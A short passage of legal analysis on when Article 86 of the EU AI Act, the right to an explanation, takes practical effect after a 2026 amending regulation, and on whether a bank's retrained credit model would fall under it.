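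A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave Article 86's starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted a month before that date, amended the act to postpone many of the rules on high-risk systems. It did not postpone Article 86, which on its wording has therefore applied since August. However, it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. For systems listed in Annex III, these rules take effect on 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that Article 86 will have little practical effect until then.

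Even after that date, the amended act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A bank that introduces its forest before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Banks regularly retrain their models on new data, so the reach of the right to an explanation will depend partly on whether regulators count retraining as a significant design change.
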